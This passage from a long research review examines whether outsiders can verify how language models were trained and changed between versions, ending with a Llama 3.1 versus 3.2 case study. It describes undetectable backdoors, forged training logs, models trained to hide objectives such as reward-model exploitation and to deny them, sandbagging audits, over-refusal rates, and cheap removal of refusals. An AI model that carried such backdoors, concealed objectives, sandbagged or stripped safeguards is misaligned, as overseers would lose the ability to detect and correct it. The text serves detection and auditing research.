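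The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer was 3.9 characters long, compared with 638.3 in March. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6%, so much of the fall came from the June version ignoring that instruction. The change in behaviour was real and could easily break software that relied on the old answers, but it doesn't show that the model lost a capability. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the ability out.

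### Noise in safety scores

Safety test results can also depend on details that nobody meant to test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on general question-and-answer data with no safety questions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

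In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced two Llama models that scored 0.73 and 0.82. Scores also varied across repeated tests of a single model. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for requesting abuse of Asian students in one test and wrote the abuse in another. A higher temperature also raised the average score for the Llama models.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 is about three times its standard error, so it is significant by an ordinary test of two rates. The two models do behave differently, but the developer changed only the seed. The test accounts for the random choice of prompts but not for the randomness of training. To argue that a new dataset or method made a model less safe, one needs several training runs with it and several without it, which an outsider comparing two released versions doesn't have.

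Scores rose with fine-tuning in every combination of model and dataset, so the increase looks more reliable than any single figure. However, the paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned, while its links lead to the base versions. If the team used the base versions, scores may have risen partly because the models were learning to answer requests at all.

The choice of test can even reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model was clearly less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench, the test that Fraser and colleagues used, but more harmful on part of another test, BeaverTails. Someone could therefore find a published test to support the claim that a new version is safer, or the claim that it is less safe.

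### From a difference to its cause

Outputs can change even when the weights do not. xAI said its Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, and users could see the effects in its answers. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored endpoints, one began to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a minor change to the software that converts tokens into text. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and they recommend it as an alarm that prompts a closer look.

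With open-weight models, an outsider can rule out many of these causes by running both versions on the same machine, with the same prompts, template and temperature. If the answers still differ by more than chance, the difference comes from the weights, but this test can't establish how the weights came to differ. A later version that answers questions about viruses badly may have gone through unlearning, or its developer may have trained it from scratch on text that left the subject out.

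## The case that training cannot be verified without records

Sceptics accept that an outsider with two versions of a model can often show that something changed, but they deny that this establishes what the developer did. Many training histories can produce models that look the same, so nobody can prove from the finished model alone what its developer trained it to do, or that nothing is hidden in it. On this view, answering these questions requires records made during training that somebody can check.

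### One model, several possible histories

In each training step, the developer's program works out how each example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Suppose a model has a single weight, and two examples would change it by 1 and 3, for an average of 2. Two other examples that would change it by 0 and 4 give the same average. The weight ends up the same either way, so nobody can tell from it which pair the developer used.

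A real model has billions of weights, so finding another batch that produces a matching update takes a search. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) drew many candidate batches at random and kept the one whose update came closest. On standard models and datasets, they could replace batches that contained a given example with batches that did not, and get nearly the same updates, which they call forging. A developer could use forging to claim that a model never learned from some document, and support the claim with a plausible log, without changing the model. The researchers conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights, and that a developer can at most prove that it ran a particular procedure.

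It is less clear how easily anyone could do this to a large language model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches suitable for forging are extremely rare in realistic data. Hiding a whole stage of safety training would also be harder than hiding one document, because the replacement data would have to teach a model to refuse without containing refusals. This is conceivable, since one of the models that Minder, Slocum and colleagues examined had learned to express a love of cats from sequences of numbers, but it is very different from what the experiments on forging tested.

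*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws a different lesson from forging, arguing that people should judge a model by what it produces instead of by its history. This is reasonable for someone worried about copyright or privacy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a developer deliberately removed a behaviour, because that is a question about history.

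### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The sceptics' best theoretical support comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the company has kept a secret key. Whoever holds the key can get any application approved by changing a few of its details.

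They prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses:

- Without the weights, a tester can send any inputs to the original and the backdoored model and compare the outputs. Finding even one input on which they differ is infeasible. This works for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist.
- With the weights and the training data, a tester still can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two simple kinds of model. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and others about finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

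"Infeasible" here means no efficient algorithm can do it. A tester with unlimited computing time could succeed, and so could someone who found a fast solution to the underlying problems. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that such problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it.

The first result limits what anyone can learn by comparing outputs. No practical number of prompts would expose the difference, although testers can usually find a rare behaviour by sending more prompts. Someone with both weight files could still see that the files differ.

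The second result weakens the case for relying on records. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a complete log of the data and code would not reveal the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a verifier would have to supply the random numbers, demand proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

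Nobody has shown that a backdoor in an ordinary open-weight language model can be made undetectable to everyone who has its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes pretrained models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models but relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

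The definition also requires that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor be vanishingly rare in ordinary use, because otherwise a tester would come across them. If a new version refuses more requests or can no longer discuss viruses, ordinary prompts will show it, so such a change can't be undetectable in this sense. The theorems are good reason to doubt anyone who certifies that a model has no hidden behaviour, but they don't suggest that a developer could remove a behaviour people use without anyone being able to notice.

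### Finding objectives that researchers planted

Auditors often do better in practice than these worst cases suggest. In the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers score answers and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Access to the training data, a kind of record, may have helped them, which weakens the result as evidence against the sceptics.

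Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues removed that advantage in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

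The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. In the most effective tools, a second language model wrote varied prompts for the agent. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
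| Many prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated test | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to investigate. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model that had it and 14 of 16 audits of another.

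Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

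At these rates, an audit can often find hidden behaviour without any records, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit would find it 58% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.21/0.71, or about 30%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls to about 44%. Both figures would be higher in practice, because audits do raise false alarms. The success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour.

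The tools that used a model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. None of them compared the altered model with the original Llama 3.3, even though it is public. The benchmark therefore tests an auditor who has only the later version, and comparing the two models might have found more.

### How closely planted objectives resemble real ones

A planted behaviour is a convenient target because the researchers know the right answer, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it may also be easy to find. They trained each behaviour deliberately and on narrow data, which tends to leave clear traces. If preference training instead makes a model slightly more deferential across thousands of subjects, an agent may have no single hidden behaviour to identify.

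In another respect, the planted behaviours are harder to find than most real changes, because the models were also trained not to confess to them. A developer who trains a model to avoid medical advice has little reason to train it to deny this, so the model may explain its policy if a user asks. Only a developer who wanted to conceal the change would need similar training.

Neither kind of planted behaviour is much like a missing ability. The closest experiment is a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the sandbagging ones. So the evidence that audits work is stronger for strange habits that a model displays than for abilities that it withholds.

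### Proof-of-learning and its failures

If the finished model isn't enough to verify training, a developer could keep a log that lets others check it. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as proof-of-learning, mainly so that developers could prove ownership of a model. The log contains checkpoints saved during training, the data used between them, and the training settings. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance.

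This tolerance leaves some room for cheating. The scheme was meant to ensure that faking a log would take as much computation as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* how to produce valid-looking logs with much less computation, by adjusting the data points until they appeared to lead to the desired model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the scheme's inventors, concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning reaches its results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists the problem as unsolved.

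### Checking a training transcript

Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheats who use less compute than honest training would. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the stricter goal of confirming that a model came from the declared data even if the developer will use a great deal of resources to hide the truth. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

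Their tests use a pattern they noticed in language models. A model is unusually good at predicting text that it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. They measure it as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on document d),

where W is a checkpoint and the held-out text is text that the model never trained on. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 2.9 to 2.7. M rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that the model trained on this document between the two checkpoints.

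The verifier then works through the transcript:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Calculate a hash of the whole dataset, combined with a number that the developer chose. This determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character anywhere in the data would change both completely, so the developer can't pick a convenient starting point or arrange the data to steer the result.
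3. For each segment between two checkpoints, sample about 1% of its documents and calculate how much M rose. If the declared order is false, about half of these documents should be above the median rise for the training data as a whole. If 65 out of 100 are above it, the chance of that happening by luck is about 0.2%.
4. Estimate how much declared data the developer might have skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out documents are in the bottom tenth for the rise in M. If 2% of a segment's documents fall below the same cut-off, the developer skipped at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the segment.
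5. Look for sudden jumps in the held-out loss or in the size of the weight changes. Put any segment that fails a check on a list, along with a few chosen at random.
6. Retrain the listed segments and compare the results with the checkpoints in the transcript.

Step 3 requires two loss calculations per sampled document, and the comparison samples require two more. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same document, so the new tests use 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or roughly 1.3%, of the compute for the original training. The retraining in the last step adds to this.

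Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and on models of up to 1 billion parameters from the Pythia family. It detected a transcript made by joining two training runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. It was also good at identifying data that the developer declared but never used.

Undeclared data are harder to find because the verifier can't measure M for documents it doesn't have. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment, the memorization test did not detect it. They identified the segment from the size of its weight changes and confirmed the finding by retraining. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct edits to the weights, so it can't rule out backdoors.

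This gap is serious for safety fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with only six weight updates. The segments in the GPT-2 experiment were 1,000 updates long, and six extra updates might well go unnoticed in one of them. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during training. It is therefore better suited to pretraining than to the later stages in which models usually learn to refuse.

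A verifier also needs access to data and weights that many developers keep secret. Shavit's earlier *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage, so that the verifier learns only the result.

### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, partly close the gap between checkpoints by recording every update. Their program stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, together with a hash of the data, and signs each entry so that it depends on the one before. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so nobody can swap in different weights between two entries undetected. The program also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced them.

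The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates repeated, training in the main multi-chip tests took at most 1.19 times as long, and the checks caught nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier studies found necessary for data poisoning.

Small changes are the hardest to catch. If someone used undeclared data in 300 updates, the chance that a random 1% sample would miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they used it in only six, the chance is 94%. Repeating half of the run's updates would reduce that to under 2%, but would take far more computation. For a short fine-tuning run, where six updates matter most, it would probably be practical for a developer to have every update repeated.

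For the practical version, Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't copy or alter the signing program without breaking the record. The program is disguised, but it runs on the developer's own computers, and a determined company might manage it. The record also has to be made during training, so it can't be used to check models that already exist.

### Cryptographic proofs and what they cost

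A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data. For training, the developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that tie the developer to specific weights and data. The proof then shows that each update followed the declared procedure. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the model.

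Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At three minutes each, 500 updates would take 25 hours to prove, which is acceptable for an important release. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per update. It attributes part of this speed to restricting updates to small additions, which leaves about a tenth as much to prove as in earlier systems for full training.

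If proving pretraining takes a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, proving one week of it would take 19 years on the same hardware. *OVIG* (2026) also describes current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models, though Peigné, Nguyen and Wang claimed in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for the largest models.

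A proof of fine-tuning would be very strong evidence about whether a model has been altered. It could show that a particular instruct model came from a particular base model through the declared updates and nothing else. But it wouldn't show what the data were meant to teach, since the developer can keep the data secret, or how the base model was made.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the computation needed to prove training by proving a test score instead. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't prepare the model for the test. The main calculations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor could use this method to check how often a model whose weights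 are secret refuses. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the test directly, so the proof adds little.

### Trusted chips and signed files

Hardware can provide evidence faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement about what it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but it requires trusting the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. They also mention having several providers repeat the same calculation and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest.

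The easiest measure is to sign the weights. The developer hashes the weights file and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can then check that a downloaded copy matches the released file exactly. This check would expose a copy of Llama that somebody had edited to stop refusing requests and uploaded under the original name.

A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't show what is in it. Meta could sign a model with a backdoor, and the signature would still be valid. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching signed claims about the data, code and settings to the exact file they describe. This stops anyone from moving the claims to another model, and any lie by the developer would be on record, but the claims could still be false.

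*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself and records hashes of the dataset and the finished model. Anyone checking the model must then trust the platform's operator, rather than the developer, about which dataset was used. The prototype handles small models for tables and images, so it mainly illustrates how such a service might work.

### What public training data add

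A developer can also publish everything, including the data, procedure, settings and weights. Liu and Sharma call this open training. Choi and colleagues could test their method on Pythia because its developer, EleutherAI, had published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. Olmo 3 is another fully open release.

Training records allow an outsider to ask when a behaviour changed and which data probably caused it. Šekrst used such records to trace denials of consciousness in Pythia and OLMo 2 to the example dialogues. With only the final weights, she could have shown that the models deny being conscious, but not where the denial came from. When a developer releases a base model and an instruct model without the data, outsiders can compare the two models but have to guess what happened in the training between them.

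A full release is still a claim by the developer, who might have left out one small dataset. But others can test the claim by training a published checkpoint on the published data and checking whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Few outsiders can afford to do this for a whole model. Repeating a single stage of fine-tuning is much cheaper, and that is usually the stage in dispute.

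### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also document the training process, the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the test results. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. They must also give companies that build the model into their own products separate information about its abilities and limits.

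Open-source providers don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

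The public summary is unlikely to reveal a removed behaviour. It describes where the data came from, largely to help copyright holders, and doesn't have to list what the developer trained the model to refuse or forget. A few thousand example refusals could have a large effect on the model but barely appear in the summary. Directional ablation uses only a few hundred prompts and no training, so there might be nothing to report.

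The technical documentation would be more informative, since it has to explain the provider's training methods and what the provider designed the model to optimise. An official who read that a provider had used unlearning on virology would know more than most outside tests could establish. But the provider writes the documentation, the public doesn't see it, and many open-weight models are exempt from the requirement.

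The law requires even less of people who modify a model later. They normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training computation, a threshold set by the Commission. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that, so the person who does it would not have to document anything under these rules.

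## Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2: what changed and what can be shown

Anyone can download the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, but Meta hasn't published the data it trained them on, so outsiders have to rely on Meta's account of most of what happened in training.

### What Meta documented

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 followed on 25 September 2024 in four sizes. The 1B and 3B models, which have 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, handle only text and can run on a phone. The 11B and 90B models also accept images. No size appears in both releases, which complicates any comparison.

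According to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the two small models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in one step. To recover the performance lost in pruning, it trained them on more text, with the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token. Meta's model card lists up to 9 trillion tokens for this stage, from a "new mix" of public online data. Meta then made the instruct versions in several rounds, using what it calls "a similar recipe" to Llama 3.1's. Each round combined SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the developer trains it on the best ones.

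Meta seems to have pruned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, since it describes pruning as part of pretraining and instruct training as a later step. If so, the small Llama 3.2 instruct models never went through Llama 3.1's safety training, and Meta trained them separately to refuse. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct could then lack a behavior that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has, even though no one removed it.

Meta built the 11B and 90B models by adding an image encoder and an adapter to existing Llama 3.1 models. The encoder turns pictures into vectors, and the adapter, a set of extra layers, feeds them to the language model. While training the adapter, Meta left the language model's weights unchanged so that developers could use the result as a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* documentation, the vision models are "functionally the same" as the Llama 3.1 text models when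 they receive only text. If so, two of the four Llama 3.2 models should answer written questions exactly as their predecessors did.

According to Meta's documentation, Llama 3.1 can call two built-in tools, Brave Search and Wolfram, while the small 1B and 3B models can call only functions that a developer describes in the prompt. Meta says it made this change to simplify tool calling for users. It doesn't explain whether it trained the small models not to use the built-in tools or just left those tools out of the training examples.

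### What the model card states about refusals

Meta writes in the model card that it put great emphasis on how its models refuse benign prompts and on the tone of their refusals. It included borderline and adversarial prompts in the safety data and changed the responses to follow tone guidelines. Meta also writes that Llama 3.2 has the same set of safety mitigations as Llama 3, and that small models will balance safety and helpfulness differently from larger ones.

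This passage probably describes an attempt to reduce needless refusals, although it doesn't say so. It gives no refusal rates for either release, and the card doesn't include the tone guidelines, the number of safety examples or a list of the subjects they covered. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta relied on its earlier tests of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, reasoning that the 1B and 3B models are less capable.

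Neither the model card nor the announcement mentions claims of consciousness or beliefs about other minds. Meta gives no full list of what it targeted, so this omission is only weak evidence that it did not target them.

### How a lineage test matches hidden units

Outsiders can check Meta's account of the pruning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops tests of whether two models share an origin. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. Models that meet this condition count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

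The tests examine the hidden units in each block, or layer, of a transformer. A block of a Llama model contains a small network that computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux).

Here x is the vector for one token. The matrices G (the "gate") and U (the "up projection") have one row for each hidden unit. The function σ acts on each number separately, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and D turns the result back into a vector for the residual stream. Shuffling the rows of G, the rows of U and the columns of D in the same way leaves the output unchanged. The order of the units is therefore arbitrary. It comes from the random starting weights, and changing it would not reduce the loss in ordinary training.

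Zhu and colleagues compare two models of the same design by matching each unit in one to a different unit in the other, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. If unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on, the models almost certainly share an origin.

This numbering no longer lines up after pruning, so models of different sizes need another method. The researchers run both models on the same text and pair the units twice, once by their gate activations Gx and once by their up-projection activations Ux. If unit 5 in the small model came from unit 9 in the large one, both pairings should match them. In unrelated models, the two pairings have no reason to agree. The test measures their agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

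r = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d_i is the difference between the numbers of the two partners found for unit i.

Suppose a model has four units. The gate pairing matches them with partners 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the up-projection pairing matches them with 3, 2, 4 and 1. The differences are 0, −1, 0 and 1, so r = 1 − 6 × 2/60 = 0.8. With four units this could easily be luck, since 4 of the 24 possible orders would agree at least as well. But with 8,192 units, even a correlation of 0.1 would happen by luck less than once in a billion billion tries.

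The p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would show at least this much agreement. A small p-value is strong evidence of a shared origin, but it doesn't measure how much the models have in common. For models of the same design, Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-values are exact, assuming that training treats all hidden units alike. They have no such proof for the version of the test that works across sizes, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

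The tests still work after extensive further training. On 21 models of one Llama design, they identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was a language model for mathematics, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models.

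### Which blocks of Llama 3.1 survive in Llama 3.2

Zhu and colleagues compared every block of Llama 3.1 8B with every block of the two small Llama 3.2 models, and counted a match when the p-value was below 0.0001. The 8B model has 32 blocks and the 3B has 28, which makes 896 pairs. At that threshold, unrelated blocks would produce about 0.09 matches on average across those pairs.

All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched a block of the 8B model, in the same order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block from that part of the network. Meta also cut the hidden units in each remaining block from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first block, the matched units were spread across the original 14,336, so Meta didn't simply keep the first 8,192.

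The test traced 13 of the 1B model's 16 blocks to the 8B model. The first six came from the 8B model's first six, and the last two from its last two. Blocks 7 to 11 came from the 8B model's blocks 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. The test found no source for blocks 12, 13 and 14. Meta may have taken them from blocks 24, 27 and 30, which would continue the pattern, and then changed them too much in later training for the test to detect a match.

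These results strongly support Meta's statement that it pruned both small models from Llama 3.1 8B. They don't confirm the distillation, because the test treats a model that only learned from another's outputs as independent. The test also can't show whether one model came from the other or both came from a third. It gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁰ for the first blocks of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, although, by Meta's account, neither came from the other.

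The test's main limitation is that it shows whether one model was derived from another, but not whether they behave differently. If Meta had trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B to refuse every medical question and another to answer them all, both would match Llama 3.1 8B equally well.

### The remark about successive releases

If Meta had trained some behaviour away between versions, researchers who follow the models closely might have noticed. A remark in the discussion section of Kim and colleagues' July 2026 study comes closest to such an observation. They ablated the refusal direction and asked the models about minds. They write that all their models at first did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when claims of self-consciousness "were suppressed", but that "this changed with each new model release". They call this apparent improvement an engineering accomplishment.

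The remark is poor evidence about Llama 3.2. Kim and colleagues give no data for it and don't name the earlier models. Their published results cover Llama-3-8B, which is older than both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, and two Gemma 2 models.

It also reports that newer models can deny being conscious and still reason well about other people, an ability that the suppression had previously damaged as a side effect. This is nearly the opposite of a developer removing a behaviour. The researchers may also have changed their prompts or their method of suppression during the study, which could give the same impression without any change by the developers.

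Someone could test the remark by giving the same theory-of-mind questions to Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the same suppression. These two models are the same size, so comparing them would be cleaner than comparing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 on theory of mind, beliefs about other minds or claims of consciousness.

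### Comparisons of refusals

There is a little more evidence about refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tests whether 16 instruct models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, refuse harmless requests. This allows a comparison of the two releases, but any difference between them could come from model size.

*aiXamine* (2025) gives Llama 3.2 3B an overall score of 93.77 out of 100 for answering safe requests, close to ChatGPT-4o's 94.39. The 3B did better than the 1B, and the paper describes Llama 3.1 8B as competitive. The 3B's high score would be surprising if Meta had made the small models much more cautious. But the model could still have new refusals on a narrow subject that the test doesn't cover.

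In older comparisons, whether Llama seems to have become more or less cautious depends on the test. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the over-refusal rate on ToxiGen rose from 6.62% for Llama 2 7B to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fulfilled 35% of unsafe requests, compared with 12% for Llama 2. Both results may be right, because the tests used different requests and models of different sizes.

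Successive releases of a model also routinely differ. *The Moving Target* (2026) gave 200 fixed test items to several generations of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma chat models, and scores changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between one release and the next. The study didn't include Llama, and it presents the figure as a description of its own small test. The figure is still useful for comparison. A five-point difference between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 would be no larger than usual, so it wouldn't suggest a deliberate change.

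### What pruning does to different abilities

Pruning could change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) removed further hidden units from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, then ran 13 tests on the pruned models without retraining them first. He removed the units whose incoming weights had the smallest range, from the most negative to the most positive. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

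| Model | Hidden units removed | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 0% | 31.1 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| 1B base | 40% | 26.9 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| 3B base | 0% | 56.1 | 26.8 | 9.4 |
| 3B base | 10% | 43.3 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 1B instruct | 0% | 45.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| 1B instruct | 40% | 26.1 | 1.7 | 14.6 |

Pruning made the base models worse at knowledge and mathematics but slightly better at following instructions. This supports the idea that pruning affects some abilities much more than others, so a loss in one area doesn't imply that a developer targeted it. But the improvement started from a very low level, since nobody had trained these models to follow instructions. The improvement also depended on how Martra chose which units to remove. With three other rules, removing just 10% of the units ruined the 1B model's predictions of ordinary text.

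The pattern reversed in the one instruct model Martra tested. Its IFEval score fell from 36.4% to 14.6%, almost the same as the score of the base model pruned by the same amount. Martra suggests that instruction tuning stores its effects in the units his rule removes first, so pruning undoes the tuning. This is possible, but the instruct model's MMLU score also fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give, so the pruning may have left the model with little ability of any kind.

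One of Martra's results shows that comparing versions by a single score can mislead. With 60% of the units removed, the 1B base model's score on one form of TruthfulQA rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. This form measures how much probability the model gives to all the true answers. Its accuracy at picking the one correct answer hardly changed, from 23.4% to 23.8%. Martra concludes that the pruned model was probably just less confident, and that the first score rose because the model spread its probabilities more evenly.

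None of this shows what happened when Meta pruned Llama 3.1. Meta hasn't published its rule for choosing units, and it trained the pruned models on trillions of tokens afterwards, which would have repaired much of the damage.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

Suppose a tester finds something that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct doesn't. Deliberate fine-tuning is one possible cause among several, and each leads to different expectations:

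| Explanation | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against the behaviour | The 3.2 base models still show it, but the instruct models don't. It returns after light retraining or an edit to the activations. |
| Pruning | The 3.2 base models already lack it and have lost unrelated knowledge too. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way removes it. |
| Smaller size | The 1B model shows it less than the 3B. Other developers' small models show it less than their large ones. |
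| Distillation | The 3.2 models copy Llama 3.1's common habits but may lose rare ones. |
| Different pretraining text | The 3.2 base models lack it, but a pruned copy of Llama 3.1 8B without the new text keeps it. |
| A new prompt template | The difference disappears when both models get the same prompt in the same format. |
| Quantization | The difference disappears when the tester uses the 16-bit weights. |

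Distillation is the least likely cause of a large change. It trains the small models to give the same probabilities as Llama 3.1, so it should preserve whatever Llama 3.1 often does. Since the small models also inherited weights from the 8B model, they may keep abilities they don't show, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did with Korean.

Meta later released versions of the small instruct models compressed by quantization, and a tester could easily download one by mistake. Meta calls them functionally equivalent to the originals, but on one test of tool use, the 1B model's score fell from 25.7 to 15.9 in one compressed version and to 23.7 in another. The second version also went through extra SFT and its own round of DPO, so it differs from the original in more than the number of digits per weight.

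Meta's own scores show how comparing base and instruct models can separate some of these explanations. These are the MMLU results from the model card:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
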